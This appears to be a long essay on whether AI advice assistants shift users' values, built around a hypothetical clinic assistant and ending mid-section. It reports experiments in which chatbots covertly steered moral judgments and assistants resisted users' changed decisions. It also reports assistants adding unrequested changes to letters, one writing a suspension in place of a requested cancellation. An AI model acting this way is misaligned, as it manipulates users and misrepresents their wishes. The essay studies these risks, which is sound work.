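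Yet Georgia reads the same words and makes the same choice in both cases. The payment gives her someone to blame, but it doesn't change how representative her reading was. Karlan's solution is to look at features of the situation that make inauthentic decisions more likely: a complex decision, a moderate degree of help from the algorithm, an opaque algorithm and a user who knows little about it. The clinic's chat assistant could easily have all four, even if nobody intends to manipulate patients.

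Ron Aboodi objected to the framework in a 2025 commentary, *Inauthentic Value Shifts Induced by AI Decision–Support?* Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, in *Inauthentic Value Shifts* (2026), summarise his objection as the claim that inauthentic value shifts may be a problem when they result from manipulation, but not in their own right. They reply that becoming alienated from one's identity is itself a problem, which designers need to take into account.

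Aboodi has a point that nobody has wronged the doctor if careful people built the assistant and its slant was an accident. But she can still lose something, just as she can lose a skill through a tool made in good faith. Aboodi's earlier work with Shlomo Cohen suggests what the loss might be. They argue that manipulation disrespects a person's "deliberative project", her continuing effort to run her life by the ideals, plans and policies she has committed herself to. An accidental slant shows her no disrespect, but it could disrupt that effort just as much. And once the clinic learns about the slant, leaving it in place is a choice, so what began as an accident may soon become wrongdoing.

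Aboodi also objects that the concern with authenticity and autonomy is unique to "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) cultures. This complicates the argument of Buijsman and colleagues, who are especially concerned about value shifts in people outside those cultures because language models tend to reflect American values. If those people don't prize authenticity, it's harder to say what they lose when their values shift.

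The objection works against a strongly individualist ideal, in which people should choose their values for themselves, but less well against practical identity, which can consist largely of roles and loyalties. Suppose a family expects the eldest son to speak for his father, who is a patient, and a year of advice from an assistant leaves the son thinking that doing so is none of his business. He may never have cared about being authentic, but he can still mind that he is no longer the son he meant to be. The clinic would have to ask him and his family whether he would mind.

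### Questions for an assessor

These questions apply to any user whose priorities seem to have changed. The user can answer most of them, but the clinic and the vendor have to help with the last two.

1. Does the advice lead the user to act against something they still care about? (Karlan)
2. Does the user want to be someone who gives this value so much weight? (Frankfurt and Dworkin)
3. Would they still accept the value if they knew how the AI had influenced them? (Christman)
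4. Which of their central commitments does it fit, and which does it conflict with? (Korsgaard)
5. Were they trying to learn to value this? (Callard)
6. Could they have steered or stopped the change, and does the system leave room for other changes they might want? (Ammann)
7. Could they discover the shift with the records, colleagues and test results they actually have? (Buijsman and colleagues, with the limit suggested above)
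8. Did anyone intend the influence, fail to care about it, or leave it in place when they could have foreseen the risk? (Susser and colleagues, Klenk and Graff)

The answers can conflict, and they call for different responses. If the doctor learns the whole history and still stands by her new priority, the clinic should not change it back, even if she could never have discovered the shift on her own. The clinic should still correct the slant and tell the other doctors, who may not feel the same way.

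## Measuring whether AI advice changes users' values

All of those questions assume that the doctor's priorities have changed, but the clinic still has to find out whether they have and whether the assistant caused the change. Researchers have looked for such changes in experiments, where they control what the AI does, and in records of real conversations.

### What can change

AI advice can change several things that people loosely call values, and each needs its own measurement.

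| What changes | Example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment on one case | "This man should have the operation" | The person rates the same case before and after the advice |
| Attitude | "Surgeons should operate on more patients over 80" | The person rates how far they agree with a general statement |
| Ranking of values active in a decision | While deciding, the doctor cares more about survival than comfort | A values questionnaire straight after the decision |
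| Lasting values | She ranks them this way in most decisions, year after year | The same questionnaire, repeated over months or years |

A change in one row doesn't establish a change in another. For example, new medical facts about one patient could change the doctor's judgment of him but not her values.

Judgments can also drift without any AI. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. They slightly favoured one answer at first but lost this bias with practice, before seeing any AI output. A short baseline would have made the effect of practice look like an effect of the AI, but the researchers collected 150 judgments from each person before introducing the AI. When the AI then disagreed with people's answers, people changed their answers about a third of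 the time.

A widely used tool for measuring values is a questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Respondents read 57 short descriptions of people who care about different things and rate how much each person is like them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The descriptions cover 19 values in four groups: openness to change (such as freedom and new experiences), self-enhancement (achievement and power), conservation (such as security and tradition) and self-transcendence (such as caring for others). Scorers subtract each person's average rating from that person's score for each value, because someone who rates every value 5 has the same priorities as someone who rates every value 3.

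Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, combined the four scores into one measure of how much people prioritise personal interests over social ones:

$$\text{personal focus} = \frac{4\,OC + 3\,SE}{7} - \frac{5\,CO + 5\,ST}{10}$$

The letters stand for the four groups in the order above, and the weights are the numbers of questions. Someone who averages 4.5 for openness to change, 3.5 for self-enhancement, 4.0 for conservation and 5.0 for self-transcendence scores −0.43, so social interests matter slightly more to her. If her self-enhancement score rose to 4.3, her result would rise to −0.09.

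A person's general ranking of values usually changes over years, but the ranking active in a decision responds to the situation. The same questionnaire can measure either one, depending on when people complete it, so a single questionnaire straight after a conversation can't separate the two.

### Biased autocomplete and attitudes

The recent experiments build on two studies from 2023. In one, Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI writing assistant that favoured one side. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with the assistant were twice as likely as those without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with it, and more likely to say afterwards that they held the opinion it favoured. In the other study, Vicente and Matute had people classify images with help from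 a biased AI. People kept making the AI's characteristic mistake after the help stopped.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal or whether felons should be allowed to vote. Some wrote alone, and others had an AI assistant that completed their sentences with arguments for one side. If someone typed "In my view", for example, the assistant might add that the death penalty should be illegal because the US constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. Afterwards, participants rated their own position on the question from 1 (no) to 5 (yes).

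People who had the biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people who didn't, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. About three-quarters of those who had the biased assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". The average shift doesn't show how many people changed sides, because half of them could have moved by a full point or nearly everyone could have moved a little. The survey also came straight after the essay, so it doesn't show whether people still held the new view a week later.

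The assistant had a stronger effect than the same suggestions shown as fixed text, so part of the influence seems to come from working the AI's arguments into one's own writing. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that attitudes also shifted among people who used none of the suggested text, so this can't be the whole explanation. Those people chose to ignore the suggestions, however, and may differ in other ways from people who wrote alone. A doctor who turns an assistant's drafts into letters to patients may be more exposed to this influence than one who only reads its summaries.

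Warnings didn't help. Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards, and their attitudes still shifted.

Warnings have worked better in other tasks. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments in which people classified items with help from a biased AI. People who knew the AI's error rate or had received a general warning copied its mistakes less. In the third experiment, though, people still followed the AI's wrong suggestions while it was advising them, and the warning helped only once they were working alone.

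The difference may arise because a warned person can look at an item again and see that the AI was wrong, while someone who reads a slanted argument about the death penalty has no such check. It may also matter whether people see the AI as an opponent. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of economic misconceptions when they perceived it as politically biased. Users of a clinic's assistant have less reason to be on guard, because it doesn't look like a political opponent.

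### Chatbots told to change moral judgments

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested people's judgments on particular cases and retested them two weeks later. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated eight scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scenario again. In four of the conversations, the chatbot discussed the scenario and tried to change the person's rating without saying so. In the other four, it chatted about a neutral topic, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs.

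The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and for one of the two at random if it was exactly 5.

| Conversation | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

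Regression to the mean, which also complicated the Polish colonoscopy study, would produce much the same pattern. High first ratings tend to fall and low ones to rise, so the chatbot nearly always pushed people in the direction their ratings would tend to move anyway. The neutral chats in the table can't rule this out because they mix high and low first ratings, whose movements cancel out.

Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the neutral-chat ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below. Straight after the chat, ratings had changed only where the chatbot had tried to change them. This is good evidence that the persuasion worked at first.

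The check is less convincing for the two-week result. Between the end of the chat and the follow-up, high ratings in the neutral condition fell, as regression to the mean predicts, while ratings the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues read this as a sign that the persuasion lasted, but it also means the gap between the two conditions narrowed.

Suppose two sets of ratings both start at 7.5, and persuasion by a chatbot lowers one of them to 7.0. Two weeks later, that set is still at 7.0, but the other has fallen to 7.1 without any persuasion. The persuaded ratings have dropped by half a point, but only 0.1 points of the drop can be due to the chatbot. Isolating the chatbot's effect requires comparing the total change from first rating to follow-up in people with similar first ratings, which Teng and colleagues don't report. Their follow-up ratings are consistent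 with a lasting effect but don't establish its size.

The published effect sizes also need to be read with care. The abstract gives the largest one at follow-up as 2.069 standard deviations, but the main text gives 2.269. Dividing the rise from 3.19 to 4.67 by the spread of the first ratings, about 1.65, gives only about 0.9. The abstract also describes the effect as growing over the two weeks, although ratings at follow-up did not differ significantly from those right after the chat. The raw changes, roughly 0.5 to 1.5 points on a nine-point scale, are easier to interpret.

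Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of the persuasion because they rated both chatbots as equally likeable and convincing. But people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still like them, so asking participants directly whether they had noticed would have provided better evidence. Participants' views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers changed little and inconsistently, which suggests that the chats had a fairly narrow effect.

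Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, avoided the problem with first ratings by choosing the direction of persuasion at random. They had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two chatbots. One chatbot reasoned from moral rules and the other from outcomes. In half of the dilemmas, harming someone would do more good than harm. In the other half, a similar harm would achieve much less. A person who cares only about outcomes rejects the harm only in the second half, whereas a strict rule-follower rejects it throughout. Researchers can estimate both tendencies from how often a person rejects the harm:

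$$U = R_{\text{low}} - R_{\text{high}} \qquad D = \frac{R_{\text{high}}}{1 - U}$$

*U* measures how much a person leans towards outcomes, and *D* measures how much they lean towards rules. *R* is the share of dilemmas in which the person rejects the harm, calculated separately for low-benefit and high-benefit harms. Someone who rejects 9 of 10 low-benefit harms and 5 of 10 high-benefit ones has a *U* of 0.4 and a *D* of about 0.83.

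Immediately after the chats, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their leaning towards rules and by 0.98 in their leaning towards outcomes, with each group leaning more towards the view its chatbot favoured. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Because participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot, regression to the mean can't explain these differences. This experiment is therefore better evidence than Teng and colleagues' study that a chatbot's moral influence can last for two weeks.

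It is less clear whether the lasting change was in participants' general principles, because they answered the same 20 dilemmas each time and may only have remembered their conclusions about those cases. Lyu and colleagues' second experiment, with 274 Americans, offers some evidence of a wider effect. People whose leaning towards rules had grown after talking to the rule-based chatbot were less willing to vote for 11 new policies that it had not discussed with them, on matters such as vaccination and gun control. The outcome-based chatbot had no comparable effect. But this analysis depends on a link between people's moral leanings and their views on policy, which something else about those people could partly explain.

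### A neutral thinking partner

The clinic's assistant is supposed to be neutral, so Rahman and colleagues' experiment is a closer model for it than a chatbot instructed to persuade. The researchers gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas from people who had asked for advice online. In one, someone had to choose between taking a better-paid job in another city and staying in the city that they and their partner preferred. For each dilemma, participants wrote their advice and then completed a different third of Schwartz's questionnaire, so that no question was repeated.

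Nobody had AI help with the first or third dilemma. For the second, 150 people discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The model had instructions to be a "thinking partner" and not to recommend an action or argue for any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

After the second dilemma, personal focus had risen by 0.43 points more with ChatGPT than in the comparison group, 0.38 more with Claude and 0.31 more with Gemini (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). These differences came mainly from higher scores for self-enhancement, while ratings of concern for others hardly changed. How much participants liked or trusted the AI did not predict how much their values changed, so a clinic can't assume that doctors who don't much like or trust an assistant are safe from its influence.

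By the third dilemma, the people who had chatted with the AI no longer differed from the comparison group. About two-thirds of the gap closed because they moved back toward their starting level, and the rest because the comparison group's personal focus kept rising slowly. Those who had chatted were still somewhat above their starting level, so without a comparison group, part of the AI's effect would have seemed to last.

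Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models share a Western emphasis on personal achievement. But people who chatted also spent about four minutes longer on the second dilemma and could raise new considerations, whereas the fixed text only restated old ones. A few more minutes of thought, or a talk with another person, might have had a similar effect. The researchers also didn't score people's recommendations, so we don't know whether these became more self-interested along with the questionnaire answers.

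A short-lived shift in values can still matter if the person makes the decision before it fades. The 81-year-old man may sign a consent form 20 minutes after talking to the clinic's assistant, and having his usual priorities return that evening won't help him. For the doctor, the concern is drift over a year of use. A shift that fades by the next task is mildly reassuring, but no participant used the AI more than once, so this experiment can't show whether repeated shifts add up.

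The difference between this result and the two-week effects may be smaller than it looks. Teng and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues both used chatbots that argued for a side, then asked people about the same cases again. Rahman and colleagues used a chatbot with no assigned side, then gave people a new dilemma. Someone could remember for two weeks why promoting a relative had come to seem less bad, even if her general priorities returned to normal within minutes.

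### Evidence from real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of influence in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They mostly measured the potential for harm, because a conversation rarely reveals what its user truly values. They counted three forms of potential harm: the AI might distort the user's beliefs, or the user might hand over to the AI either moral judgments or actions that involve their values.

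They rated each form as absent, mild, moderate or severe. For moral judgments, a mild case involves a user occasionally asking for the AI's opinion on a question of values. In a moderate case, the user regularly treats the AI as the judge of right and wrong, for example by asking it whether she is a good person. In a severe case, she relies on it systematically and might say she trusts only its ethical guidance.

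A small Claude model first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, which left about 110,000. A larger model then rated and described these, and the researchers grouped the descriptions to find common patterns without reading the conversations. To test the ratings, they compared the model's ratings of 50 other conversations with a person's. The two matched exactly 74 percent of the time and were within one level 96 percent of the time.

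Severe risk to value judgments occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe risk of any of the three forms occurred in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 percent of those about healthcare, and under 1 percent of those about software. Where value judgments were at risk, users typically asked who was in the wrong, and the AI gave a verdict, for example that a partner was "toxic". Few users disputed these verdicts.

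These rates are rough, especially for severe cases. If the rating model wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, that error alone would produce a rate of 0.05 percent. The large difference between the rates for relationships and software is probably more reliable than any single figure.

Sharma and colleagues also searched for realised harm, such as the Claude-drafted messages that users regretted. They found no case in which a user's value judgments had become distorted. This is weak evidence that such cases don't occur, because the researchers had no confirmed example to test their detector on, and nobody knows how many cases it would miss. The detector apparently did flag some cases in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, since the paper reports how users rated the flagged ones.

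That set contained more than 500,000 conversations. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three forms of harm. They also did so for conversations in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were lower than average only where there were signs of distorted values or actions, often because the user had expressed regret. So a clinic can't treat high satisfaction with its assistant as a sign that the assistant doesn't change people's values.

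The ratings don't prove that users prefer to hand over their judgment. People who rate conversations may not be typical users, and they rated the whole conversation without seeing alternative replies. But developers use human ratings to train AI models, so the pattern could affect how the models behave. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score possible replies during training, on 360 prompts written to elicit replies that take over the user's judgment. Choosing the highest-scoring replies did not much change how often this happened.

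Even with better detectors, transcripts wouldn't show what someone valued before the conversation or what they did afterwards. Sharma and colleagues also analysed each conversation separately, so they couldn't see a gradual change across many of them. A bigger problem for the clinic is that their ratings for value judgments depend on users asking the AI for moral opinions. A doctor who reads a thousand factual-looking summaries never asks for one, so her conversations might all be rated as free of risk to her values, even if they had changed how she weighs survival against comfort.

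### A test plan for the clinic's assistant

The clinic would learn more from an experiment that measures this trade-off directly. Schwartz's questionnaire is too broad for this, since its 19 values don't include survival or comfort in old age. A better measure would use hypothetical patients.

1. **Baseline.** Before using the assistant, each doctor reads about 20 invented cases with the medical facts stated. One patient can expect six comfortable months without an operation. With it, he faces a hard recovery and a permanent bag. The doctor says how many months he would have to live after the operation before she would recommend it. She also estimates how well such patients usually recover, so that the clinic can tell whether her beliefs have changed.
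2. **Comparison group.** For three months, half of the doctors use the assistant's summaries and the rest get the same facts in a plain table. The clinic assigns them at random and ignores their baseline answers, so that regression to the mean affects both groups equally.
3. **Delayed follow-up.** Doctors judge new invented cases at the end of the three months, and another new set after a month without the assistant. New cases keep them from repeating answers they remember. The clinic shuffles the three sets of cases among the doctors in case one set is harder than another.
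4. **Awareness question.** At the end of the three months, the clinic asks all doctors whether the material they read favoured an option, whether their own recommendations have changed, and in which direction.

The effect of the assistant is the change in its group minus the change in the comparison group. The results might look like this:

| Average months needed to recommend surgery | Baseline | After three months | After a month without the assistant |
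|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's summaries | 12.0 | 9.5 | 10.2 |
| Plain table | 12.0 | 11.5 | 11.4 |

Doctors with the assistant have lowered the minimum gain in life for which they would recommend surgery by 2.5 months. Doctors without it have lowered theirs by 0.5 months, so the assistant's effect is 2.0 months. A month later, the effect is 1.2 months, so more than half of it has lasted.

A trial would need about 63 doctors in each group to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, by the formula used for training tools, or about 32 in each group if the doctors' baseline answers predict their later ones well. As with those tools, the vendor or several hospitals together would have to run the trial.

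Patients need a separate test, because most face the choice only once and a brief shift in their values is enough to affect it. The vendor could ask volunteers of a similar age to imagine the man's situation, read either one of the assistant's summaries or a plain table, and choose a treatment straight away. It could also randomly vary whether survival or comfort comes first. If the order alone changes what people choose, it could be affecting real patients too.

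The awareness question should start with an open prompt, such as "Did anything about the summaries stand out?", since asking about bias first may lead people to report it. The comparison group should answer too, because some people will see a slant even in a plain table. If most doctors with the assistant say their recommendations haven't changed, but the group's average has moved by two months, the clinic has found the kind of unnoticed shift that worries Buijsman and colleagues. The clinic can tell the doctors about the group's result, but it should be cautious about telling any one doctor that she has changed, since 20 cases may be too few to distinguish a real shift from ordinary variation in one person's answers.

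## Designing advice that leaves value judgments to the user

Suppose the trial shows that the assistant has shifted the clinic doctors' recommendations by two months. The vendor can rewrite the summaries, but any wording will favour something, so doctors and patients also need ways to keep their own priorities. Buijsman and colleagues suggest combining interruptions that prompt reflection (positive friction) with adapting the assistant to the user's values, because an assistant whose values are far from the user's would cause more shifts than anyone could stop to examine.

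### Positive friction

Interface designers usually try to remove delays, but some who work on privacy have proposed adding a few so that people think about what they value before they share data. The clinic's assistant could similarly ask the 81-year-old man, before showing him any options, what he wants more time for and what would make a day not worth having. It would save his answer in his own words and show it beside the options. Once a month, it could also give the doctor an anonymised case of her own from last year, ask what she would recommend now, and then show her what she recommended at the time.

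Buijsman and colleagues expect that people who notice a shift can then accept or reject it. But noticing an influence may not protect people from it, since telling them about a biased autocomplete tool didn't stop their attitudes from moving. The man's saved answer might work better than those warnings because it is about him rather than the tool, but the autocomplete experiments didn't test anything like it.

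Even if the saved answer doesn't prevent a shift in the user's views, it helps the user discover one, as the awareness condition requires. A doctor who sees that she would have advised against surgery last March can ask a colleague which of her two views is better. Helping people notice such shifts is a more modest and realistic aim for friction than making them immune to influence.

Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, tested what happens when an assistant questions a decision. In an invented investment scenario, 360 Americans worked with an AI assistant on a letter supporting a start-up. The main investor then pulled out most of its money. All the participants chose to withdraw as well, and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter. The assistant wrote it for some participants, but for others it reopened the decision (with or without reminding them of their earlier reasons),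 asked permission to give advice, or openly opposed the letter. The researchers had scripted all of its replies.

The interruptions had a large effect. When Yang included 125 people who had been excluded because of a recruitment problem, 89 percent of those with the compliant assistant sent a letter, compared with 55 percent of those who met one of the four kinds of interruption. Some of those interrupted may have reconsidered, and others may have just given up. The 55 percent figure includes people whose assistant openly opposed the letter, so a gentle question might have had a smaller effect. But designers can't assume that asking a question won't affect the user's decision.

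### Adapting to the user's values

An adaptive assistant could keep a list of what it thinks the user cares about, show the remarks each entry is based on, and let the user correct it. Its summaries would then start with the outcomes that matter most to that user. A clinic using such an assistant has to decide whether summaries follow the doctor's list or the patient's. If a patient reads a summary adapted to the doctor, the doctor's priorities will look like part of the medical facts.

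Inferring values from conversation is difficult. In *AI and My Values*, 20 people texted a chatbot for a month, and an AI system then predicted their answers to Schwartz's values questionnaire. The predictions agreed moderately with their actual answers, but the system overestimated how much they valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition. If a patient wanted his family to decide, the same error would lead an assistant to stress his personal choice. Some participants liked seeing themselves reflected in the results, and 13 of the 20 ended the study convinced that AI can understand human values. People may therefore accept a profile without noticing its errors.

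An accurate profile can cause problems too, because people change their minds. Yang also had six models discuss a past dismissal with a simulated executive for ten rounds. The executive then changed their mind and asked for a letter that went against the position they had reached together. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the letter in 4 of 45 conversations, and GPT-5.5 wrote it in all 45. Five of the models also got the same requests with no history and wrote every letter, so the earlier conversation caused the resistance. These are no longer the leading models, and newer ones may behave differently.

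This kind of resistance is at least easy to see. Of the 197 letters the models did write, 71 contained changes nobody had requested, such as an added apology. In the experiment with people, one version of the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment instead of cancelling it. Three-quarters of the 60 people in that group sent it, including 11 who said afterwards that they had wanted to cancel. The clinic's assistant could do similar damage if the man decided against surgery and it drafted a note telling his surgeon that he wanted more time to think.

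An assistant that adapts to a doctor's values can also end up flattering her. If she believes that disabled patients gain little from longer life, the assistant shouldn't arrange its summaries to suit that belief. The clinic can let the assistant adapt where medical ethics leaves room for doctors to differ, but elsewhere it has to keep the assistant's approach the same for every doctor.

### A model of people held to their past values

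Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, used a mathematical model to study assistants that learn people's values from the past. *V* stands for a person's values, *M* for the assistant's picture of them, and *E* for the values that best fit current social conditions, which drift steadily. In the simplest version, with one person and one assistant,

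$$\dot V = \alpha\,(M - V) + w\,(E - V), \qquad \dot M = \lambda\,(V - M)$$

The dots mean rates of change. The assistant draws the person towards its picture with strength *α*, the person adapts to conditions at rate *w*, and the assistant updates its picture at rate *λ*. Because the picture comes from the past, it trails the person and pulls them backwards. In the long run the person's values are out of date by

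$$\text{lag} = \frac{1}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

steps of the drift. The table works this out for *w* = 0.05, the standard setting in the paper's simulations. Its second row uses the standard values of *α* and *λ* as well.

| Assistant | Pull (*α*) | Updating (*λ*) | Steps the person is behind conditions | Steps the picture is behind the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No influence | 0 | – | 20 | – |
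| Moderate pull, slow updating | 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 | 10 |
| Strong pull, slow updating | 0.4 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 |
| Strong pull, fast updating | 0.4 | 0.4 | 40 | 2.5 |

Updating four times as fast cancels the extra delay from making the pull four times as strong. In simulations of a sudden change in norms, people took much longer to recover when the pull was strong and updating was slow.

The last column matters because it shows the gap a user can notice, since she judges an assistant by how well it seems to know her. That gap is 10 steps in both rows with slow updating, but she is 100 steps behind in one and only 40 in the other. She therefore can't tell from a good fit how much the assistant is holding her back. Tomašev and colleagues describe a related "trust trap", in which people keep using an assistant that agrees with them while both fall out of touch.

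This model measures utility by how closely someone's values match current norms, so a person who resists a cruel norm counts as "worse off". Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no ethical claim and that such resistance can be morally necessary. For the clinic, it makes more sense to read *E* as the values the doctor would develop through her patients and colleagues without the assistant's influence. The arithmetic is the same, but the result is then about her own development. It still assumes that her values are changing for the better.

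The paper's proposed remedy also depends on *E*. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the assistant should influence the user less and update faster when the user is far from current conditions. That requires someone to measure how far the user's values are from the right ones, which is the judgment the design was supposed to leave to the user. Updating quickly in all cases avoids this problem, but they warn that it could make the system swing back and forth. For example, the assistant might rewrite the man's profile in response to his mood after one bad night.

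### Assistants that ask for reasons

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, describes the Anchoring Problem. An advisor that "drops anchor" holds people to values they have outgrown, while one that "chases the horizon" accepts every excuse as a change of heart. In Lang's example, a lapsed vegetarian asks whether to eat the meat a generous host has served. The advisor reminds her of her ideals, and she replies that they aren't hers. The advisor may have misunderstood her from the start, her values may have changed, or she may be giving in to temptation and disowning a value she still holds.

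In Lang's solution, "co-reasoning", the advisor keeps one model of the user as she is and another of the person she hopes to become, and tries to help her close the gap. When her stated values, her hopes and her conduct don't match, it points this out and asks why. Either side can ask the other for reasons. The advisor needs more support to revise its models for a sudden, large and unexplained change than for a small one, and if the evidence is unclear it leaves them unchanged. It can't veto her decision, and it never tells her what is right or wrong, only what she might tell herself if she were more like the person she wants to be.

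This is a good description of what a thoughtful friend does, but I would hesitate to put it in a hospital unchanged.

A patient may refuse an operation without giving reasons, and a frightened man may take a demand for them as pressure to return to his earlier answer. Lang replies that users only have to show that their values have changed, not defend the new ones. Even so, an advisor that keeps its old picture of the user until he convinces it otherwise is anchoring him to his earlier answer in the meantime. Yang's results suggest a safer approach, in which the assistant keeps a view based on the earlier conversation to itself until the user asks for it. When the executive asked the six models for their opinion, 268 of 270 replies gave such a view, including all 45 from GPT-5.5, the only model that had written every letter.

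Lang also accepts that an advisor may put ideas into people's heads while claiming to describe them, especially people who are isolated or think the machine knows them better than they know themselves. The proposed default is a cautious style that sticks to facts and uses the least slanted wording available.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes "value-stewardship agents", which try to find out what people mean by the values they name. If a user asks for help with healthy living, the agent asks what she cares about in being healthy, which might be energy and the pleasure of moving, instead of simply working to improve her blood-test results. It records her answer in a form she can inspect and dispute, and it tries to meet her immediate goals without eroding her other values. For the man with the tumour, "comfort" might turn out to mean being able to sit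 in his garden, which some patients with a bag could still do.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried interviews of this kind in a study described by Edelman and colleagues. A language model asked Americans how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some began with a fixed answer from the Bible, but after further questions they spoke of giving her the chance to talk to trusted people with more life experience. In a representative sample, 89 percent thought the process and its result were fair.

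People can find an interview fair even when its questions steer their answers. The method filters out slogans and bare instructions because it doesn't count them as values. A devout patient might object that he does value obeying scripture, and that the questions replaced this with something milder. Edelman and colleagues list as an open question how to tell real moral help from subtle manipulation.

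### Several positions, or none

Another design shows several value positions side by side. The assistant could write a short case for the operation as someone who puts time first would make it, a case against it from someone who puts comfort first, and a third from someone who mainly wants to spare his family. The man can then see the values behind each case and that sensible people disagree. But the vendor chooses which positions appear, and the man may pick the nearest one when none of them matches his own. A blank space where he can write his own position would help a little.

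The assistant could also decline to give a verdict. That prevents the most obvious kind of influence, but the thinking partner instructed not to recommend anything still shifted people's answers for a while. Declining can even make influence harder to notice, because readers who see no recommendation have less reason to look for a slant.

### When people want advice

Part of the case for plain moral advice is that a patient who reads "I would have the operation" knows he has read an opinion and can reject it. He may have asked because he is tired, or because he wants something definite to disagree with. Patients ask doctors what they would do, and few people think a doctor who answers has taken over the patient's life. Refusing to answer an adult's direct question because the answer might sway him treats him as less capable than he is.

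Lang objects that an advisor built around one moral outlook is of little use to people who don't already share it. Lang also borrows the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of a hard choice, in which neither option is better overall and the person decides by committing to one. If the man's choice is like that, there is no correct verdict for the assistant to find. One model may also advise thousands of patients, so a small bias in its verdicts would affect many more people than one doctor's.

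These are reasons for the assistant to be careful about how it gives an opinion, but they don't rule out giving one. It could wait until the man has written down his own priorities and asks for its opinion, then say which value its answer depends on and what would make the other choice better. The clinic should also offer him a conversation with his doctor, who can see how he reacts to the answer.

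### The charge of paternalism

Friction is open to a similar complaint. The man may have thought about death for years, and he now has to reflect before he can see his options on a screen. Buijsman and colleagues want friction to support self-government, but someone else decides when he has to stop and what he has to think about. In the study of people choosing exercises with AI advice, those who had to commit to a choice first felt less autonomous, which gives the complaint some support.

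How much a prompt to reconsider pressures a patient depends on its design. A question the patient can skip takes a few seconds, while a locked page overrides him. If the assistant asks "Are you sure?" only when a patient turns surgery down, it favours surgery, even if the wording is polite. The clinic can avoid this by asking everyone the same question at the same point, whichever option they prefer. It can also let patients turn the questions off. Those who do may include some who would have gained most from the questions, but a clinic that takes autonomy seriously will have to accept that.

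### What developers publish

Few clinics train their own language models, so an assistant's developer partly determines how it behaves. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from Claude, and the company uses it in training. Under this document, Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse doing so on reflection. On divisive questions, Claude should generally give balanced information without volunteering an opinion.

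OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Under its 2025 versions, models may not pursue their own agenda by steering users. They should present the main views on disputed questions fairly and support people's relationships with others instead of encouraging emotional dependence. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should relate to teenagers and handle false premises, and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

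Anthropic and OpenAI agree on a good deal, but they approach dependence differently. Anthropic's test is based on what the user would endorse, much like Frankfurt's and Dworkin's accounts, and it has the same weakness, because long use may change what the user endorses. OpenAI's rule about ties to other people is easier to check from outside, but it is little help with a doctor who has plenty of friends and whose priorities have drifted.

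Neither document settles how to summarise a choice about surgery. Anthropic says it may give Claude supplementary guidelines on matters such as medical advice. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany criticises the constitution's section on these guidelines as brief and abstract, and finds it unclear what sources they draw on. The vendor of the clinic's assistant will probably add its own instructions, which the clinic should ask to see.

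A published rule is only a statement of intent. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec. These tests are useful to buyers, but a model could pass a test for balance on political questions and still give survival in months while describing comfort only vaguely when comparing treatments.

### One question answered three ways

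Suppose the man asks the assistant whether he should have the operation. His doctors expect him to live about 18 months if he has it, and he would spend the first three recovering and may need a permanent bag. They expect him to live about six months without it, mostly at home and feeling well. Earlier in the week he told the assistant that he loves his garden and hopes to see his granddaughter marry next spring. The table gives three possible answers and shows where each could steer him.

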